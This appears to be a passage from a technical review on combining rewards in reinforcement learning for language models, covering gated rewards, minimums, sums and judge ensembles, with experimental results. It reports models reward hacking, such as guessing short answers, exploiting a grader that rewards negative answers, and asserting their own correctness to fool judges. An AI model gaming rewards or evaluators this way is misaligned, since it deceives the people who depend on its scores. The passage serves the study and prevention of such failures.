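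The strict preservation result applies to any two policies, so a minimum, maximum or nonnegative weighted sum of returns passes on a given pair if every proxy does. But optimising each proxy leads to a different policy, so each proxy is tested on a different pair. In the four-action example, proxy A passes when the first action is compared with the reference policy, and proxy B passes when the second action is. Optimising their average leads to the compromise, which neither test covered, and both proxies fail when it is compared with the reference policy.

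The weaker standard helps the maximum of returns most, because its best policy is one the designer has already tested. With an average or a minimum, the designer has to optimise the combination first and then compare the resulting policy with the reference. Similarly, in their analysis of combined rewards, Li and colleagues say that hacking occurs if the policy that training reaches has a lower true return than one that favours the main objective.

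## What training on combined rewards has shown

A bad training result can show that a combination is hackable, but a good one doesn't show that it is unhackable, because training may never reach the policies that a hackable combination ranks wrongly. In every experiment below, at least one proxy was already hackable before it was combined, so none of them tests the preservation result.

### A main reward and an easier one

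Developers often add an easy auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, to a harder main reward, such as correctness. Li and colleagues model this as a single choice among three behaviours, with both rewards equal to 0 or 1:

- **Pursuing brevity** always earns the brevity reward, and also earns correctness with probability η.
- **Pursuing correctness** earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns correctness alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.
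- **Doing neither** earns nothing.

The table applies each rule to individual responses and averages the results, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 as in the earlier example from the same paper.

| Rule | Pursuing brevity | Pursuing correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 + η = 1.1 | 2η + (1 − η)ρ = 1.01 |
| Maximum | 1 | η + (1 − η)ρ = 0.91 |
| Minimum or product | η = 0.1 | η = 0.1 |

Under the sum and the maximum, pursuing brevity gets (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09 more reward on average than pursuing correctness. This difference equals the probability that an attempt at correctness receives no reward.

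Li and colleagues prove that this lead determines the outcome of training with GRPO, a method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. Their theorem covers any combination rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the combined reward when either rises, and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, the model eventually always pursues brevity, even if it mostly pursued correctness at the start. The theorem describes training under the average update and leaves out the randomness of updates in a real run.

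The main step of the proof pairs the outcomes of the two behaviours so that they earn both rewards on the same occasions. In the other pairs, pursuing brevity earns one reward, while pursuing correctness earns one or none. Pursuing brevity therefore never earns less, and its average GRPO score is higher.

The effect can take a long time to appear. In one calculation, the model starts by pursuing correctness 45 per cent of the time, brevity 5 per cent and neither 50 per cent. Correctness gains at first, because it earns more reward than pursuing neither and the model samples it far more often than brevity. Brevity then overtakes it and reaches 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates.

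The theorem does not cover the minimum, because the minimum is 0 when a response earns only one of the rewards. Both behaviours have the same chance of earning the minimum reward, so the average update favours whichever is more common at the start. If no response can earn both rewards, the minimum is always 0 and the model learns nothing.

The minimum of expected returns is also 0.1 for each behaviour alone, but it is highest when brevity is pursued 47 per cent of the time and correctness 53 per cent, which gives an average of 0.53 on both rewards. If only correctness matters, the minimum of returns is therefore hackable, because moving from always pursuing correctness to this mixture raises the minimum from 0.1 to 0.53 and lowers correctness from 0.91 to 0.53.

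Whether pursuing brevity counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If the true reward is correctness alone, pursuing brevity is hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, it is hacking whenever ρ is above 1/9. In that second case, with the values in the table, the true return falls from 0.83 to 0.19. But if brevity is worth as much as correctness, the plain sum is the true reward and pursuing brevity is the right choice.

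### Experiments on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues tested the rules on Qwen and Llama language models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. The main reward was for correctly answering a mathematics problem or writing a program that passed all its tests. In mathematics, one auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens. Another imitated a flawed grader by rewarding negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. In programming, one auxiliary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Another was for programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

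The comparison included the plain sum, a sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1, and the minimum, which equals the product when rewards are 0 or 1. It also included a "soft AND" that transforms each reward before adding them. With only two possible values per reward, the soft AND gives GRPO exactly the same signal as the plain sum.

The table shows mathematics results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. The gated rule, which the paper proposes, rewards the auxiliary behaviour only when the answer is correct.

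| Training reward | Pass@4, brevity | Average tokens, brevity | Pass@4, negative answers | Share of answers negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

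With the brevity reward, the sums and the minimum all produced a model that guesses an answer without working it out.

We can check whether this is hacking by comparing the model trained on each rule with the model trained on correctness alone, scoring both by that rule. We can calculate these scores from the rates of correct and short answers that Li and colleagues report for the brevity setting. The model trained on correctness alone gets 50.3 per cent of single answers right.

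| Rule | Score of the correctness-only model | Score of the model trained on the rule | Accuracy of the model trained on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, halved | 0.35 | 0.60 | 20.7% |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.21 | 20.5% |
| Gated | 0.31 | 0.39 | 43.8% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 20.0% |

The plain sum, the minimum and the gated rule are all hackable with respect to correctness, since in each case the score is higher and the accuracy is lower. The gated rule loses much less accuracy than the other two, and a designer who values short answers may accept that loss. Even the plain sum's result is a net loss only if the designer values a correct answer more than about 2.7 times as much as a short one.

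The collapse with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is a failure to maximise the reward rather than hacking, because the trained model scores worse on its own reward than the correctness-only model does. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause this. If none of the sampled answers to a hard prompt is correct, the rewards in the group are all 0 or 0.1, and dividing by their standard deviation gives the same scores as rewards of 0 or 1, so weighting by 0.1 has no effect.

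The same thing happens in the three-behaviour model. Pursuing correctness has the higher expected reward whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main weight is below ρ. But when ρ = 0.2 and no response can earn both rewards, GRPO still leads to pursuing brevity even if the auxiliary weight is a thousandth of the main weight.

Training also failed to maximise the minimum. The gated model gives answers that are both correct and short 33 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the model trained on the minimum. However, the guessing model has a slightly higher plain sum than the gated one, at 0.60 against 0.57.

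If the minimum is taken over average rewards instead of for each answer, the gated model scores 0.44, compared with about 0.2 for the models trained on correctness alone, the plain sum or the per-answer minimum. None of the experiments trained a model to maximize the minimum of average rewards.

Reducing the auxiliary weight was unreliable, because a weight that is safe for one model can fail for another. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the reward for negative answers. With every weight, nearly all answers eventually became negative and accuracy fell to 2 or 3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for training on correctness alone. A weight of 0.1 did not have these effects on the larger Qwen3-4B.

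A run can also look safe for a long time before it fails. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a plain sum that included the negative-answer reward kept up with the correctness-only model for most of its training, then collapsed to 4 per cent accuracy, while the correctness-only model ended at 71 per cent.

The minimum did better on the two Llama models when the auxiliary reward was for brevity, with a limit of 128 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 55 and 62 per cent because the models still reasoned within the limit. The gated rule reached 66 and 63 per cent, and training on correctness alone reached 77 per cent on both models. How much accuracy falls therefore depends on the model and the limit as well as the rule.

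### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

With correctness as the main reward, the gated rule is

correctness × (1 + λ · brevity) / (1 + λ), with λ > 0.

At λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. In the three-behaviour model, pursuing brevity then scores 0.1 and pursuing correctness scores 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that with these rewards, GRPO's average updates lead to pursuing correctness from any starting point if ρ > 0 and η < 1.

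The gated rule is still hackable against correctness in that model. Compare these two policies:

| Policy | Correctness | Gated score |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue correctness 15% of the time, otherwise do neither | 0.137 | 0.076 |
| Always pursue brevity | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the gated score and lowers correctness, so the gated score and correctness are a hackable pair. Training doesn't end at the second policy, because a policy that always pursues correctness scores far higher than either. It provably ends at the best policy.

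Li and colleagues choose which reward controls the gate by training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picking the reward that changed the model least. They reason that an easily exploited reward pulls the model towards responses it would almost never have given before. This method chose correctness every time, and the auxiliary rewards changed the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as much as correctness did. They acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches the true one.

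On programming tasks, training with the gated rule was about as accurate as training on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B trained with the gated rule and a reward for fast programs reached a pass@4 of 0.595, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.350 for the plain sum. Its programs were also slightly faster than those of the correctness-only model.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a document collection. The reward was a weighted sum of correctness, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive or repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Verma then multiplied the other terms by a factor that is zero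 for a wrong answer and rises with correctness.

This evidence is weaker than the controlled comparison. In a later test without the gate, the model did worse but did not collapse. Two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave different average accuracies, 30.8 and 23.1 per cent.

A sum of correctness and brevity rewards can work. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics problems using its own judgements as rewards. They asked it whether each answer was correct and whether it was 200 to 500 characters long, then added the log probabilities of "yes" to get the reward. The solutions became almost half as long, with no significant loss of accuracy.

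Several differences from the failed sums could explain this. A bare guess is too short to earn the length reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an answer that is very unlikely to be correct gets a low total however good its length. The problems were also easier, with accuracy above 90 per cent, and in the three-behaviour model pursuing brevity has only a small lead when the success rate is near 1. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

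### Which errors an ensemble removes

An ensemble combines several estimates of the same quality, not rewards for different things. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared the mean of several reward models with the minimum and with a score that penalises disagreement. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary of the results, cautious rules can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the preference labels are noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members differ from the start of pretraining, not only in their final training. But all the members still shared some errors, which optimisation could exploit.

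Afrin and Shihab work out how much error survives averaging. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, which here has nothing to do with the success rate above. As with the averaged proxies earlier, the variance of their average error is σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J. The expected disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores around their mean, is

σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J,

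provided that no judge is consistently more generous than the others on a given prompt. These two quantities add up to σ². Averaging removes exactly the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, and the part that survives is invisible in it. With four judges, the split is:

| Correlation between errors | Share of variance that survives averaging | Share visible as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
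| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 7.5% |

Averaging J judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ reduces variance as much as averaging J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent judges. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four judges from three model families and found them equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Assuming equal variances, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

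### What a limited search can exploit

The variance of the average error also limits how much damage a search can do. Suppose a model generates K answers and the one with the highest average score wins. Let q be an answer's true quality and e its average error, leaving out any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the search picks answer s when answer b is really the best, then q(s) + e(s) ≥ q(b) + e(b), so

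q(b) − q(s) ≤ e(s) − e(b).

The quality lost is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K answers. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected loss is at most

2√(2v · ln K).

Increasing the number of answers from 2 to 32 raises this limit by a factor of about 2.2. Using four independent judges instead of one would halve the limit, but four judges equivalent to 1.5 independent ones would lower it by only 18 per cent.

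This guarantee is weaker than unhackability because it limits the expected loss without ruling out reversals. The same limit holds when earlier scores guide the search for later answers, but only if the errors still meet the same conditions given all the earlier answers and scores. The guarantee does not cover training in which the model keeps adapting to the judges' weaknesses and makes their errors larger.

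### Comparing the mean with the minimum

Afrin and Shihab also compared combination rules directly, using five judges to choose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Using the mean of the judges' scores led to a correct choice for 12 of those 44, using the minimum for 13, and using only the judge that had done best on separate data for 9. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear.

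Using more judges had a small but clearer effect. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The mean overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than the minimum did. The model solved only about 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, so the results may differ for a stronger model.

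The mean has a weakness in longer training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a model trained on an ensemble's mean score quickly finds responses that some members overrate and others don't. A few very high scores can raise the mean even if the other members score the response poorly. The minimum would not reward such a response unless the lowest score also rose. But if every member overrates a response, both the mean and the minimum rise.

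*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for averaging rewards. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained models by the distance between their training rewards on the original model's responses. If averaging brings the proxy closer to the true reward, more of the gain in proxy reward carries over to the true reward.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proves that its method, which takes the minimum over an ensemble for each response, produces a policy nearly as good as any whose responses the data cover well, given finitely many prompts and responses and enough data. In tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary direct preference optimisation, which trains one model on the preferences without a separate reward model. The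 improvement may have come from using several models rather than from taking the minimum.

Rentschler and Roberts tested averaging over a much longer training run. With a single judge, accuracy on school mathematics rose above 90 per cent, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add claims that the answer must be correct. They then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges based on different models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wrong answers that most judges accepted.

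Giving a single judge the correct answers to a few problems worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10 per cent of the training problems, and fell only slightly when it had them for 1 per cent. The known answers provided outside evidence of quality, which the judges' scores could not.
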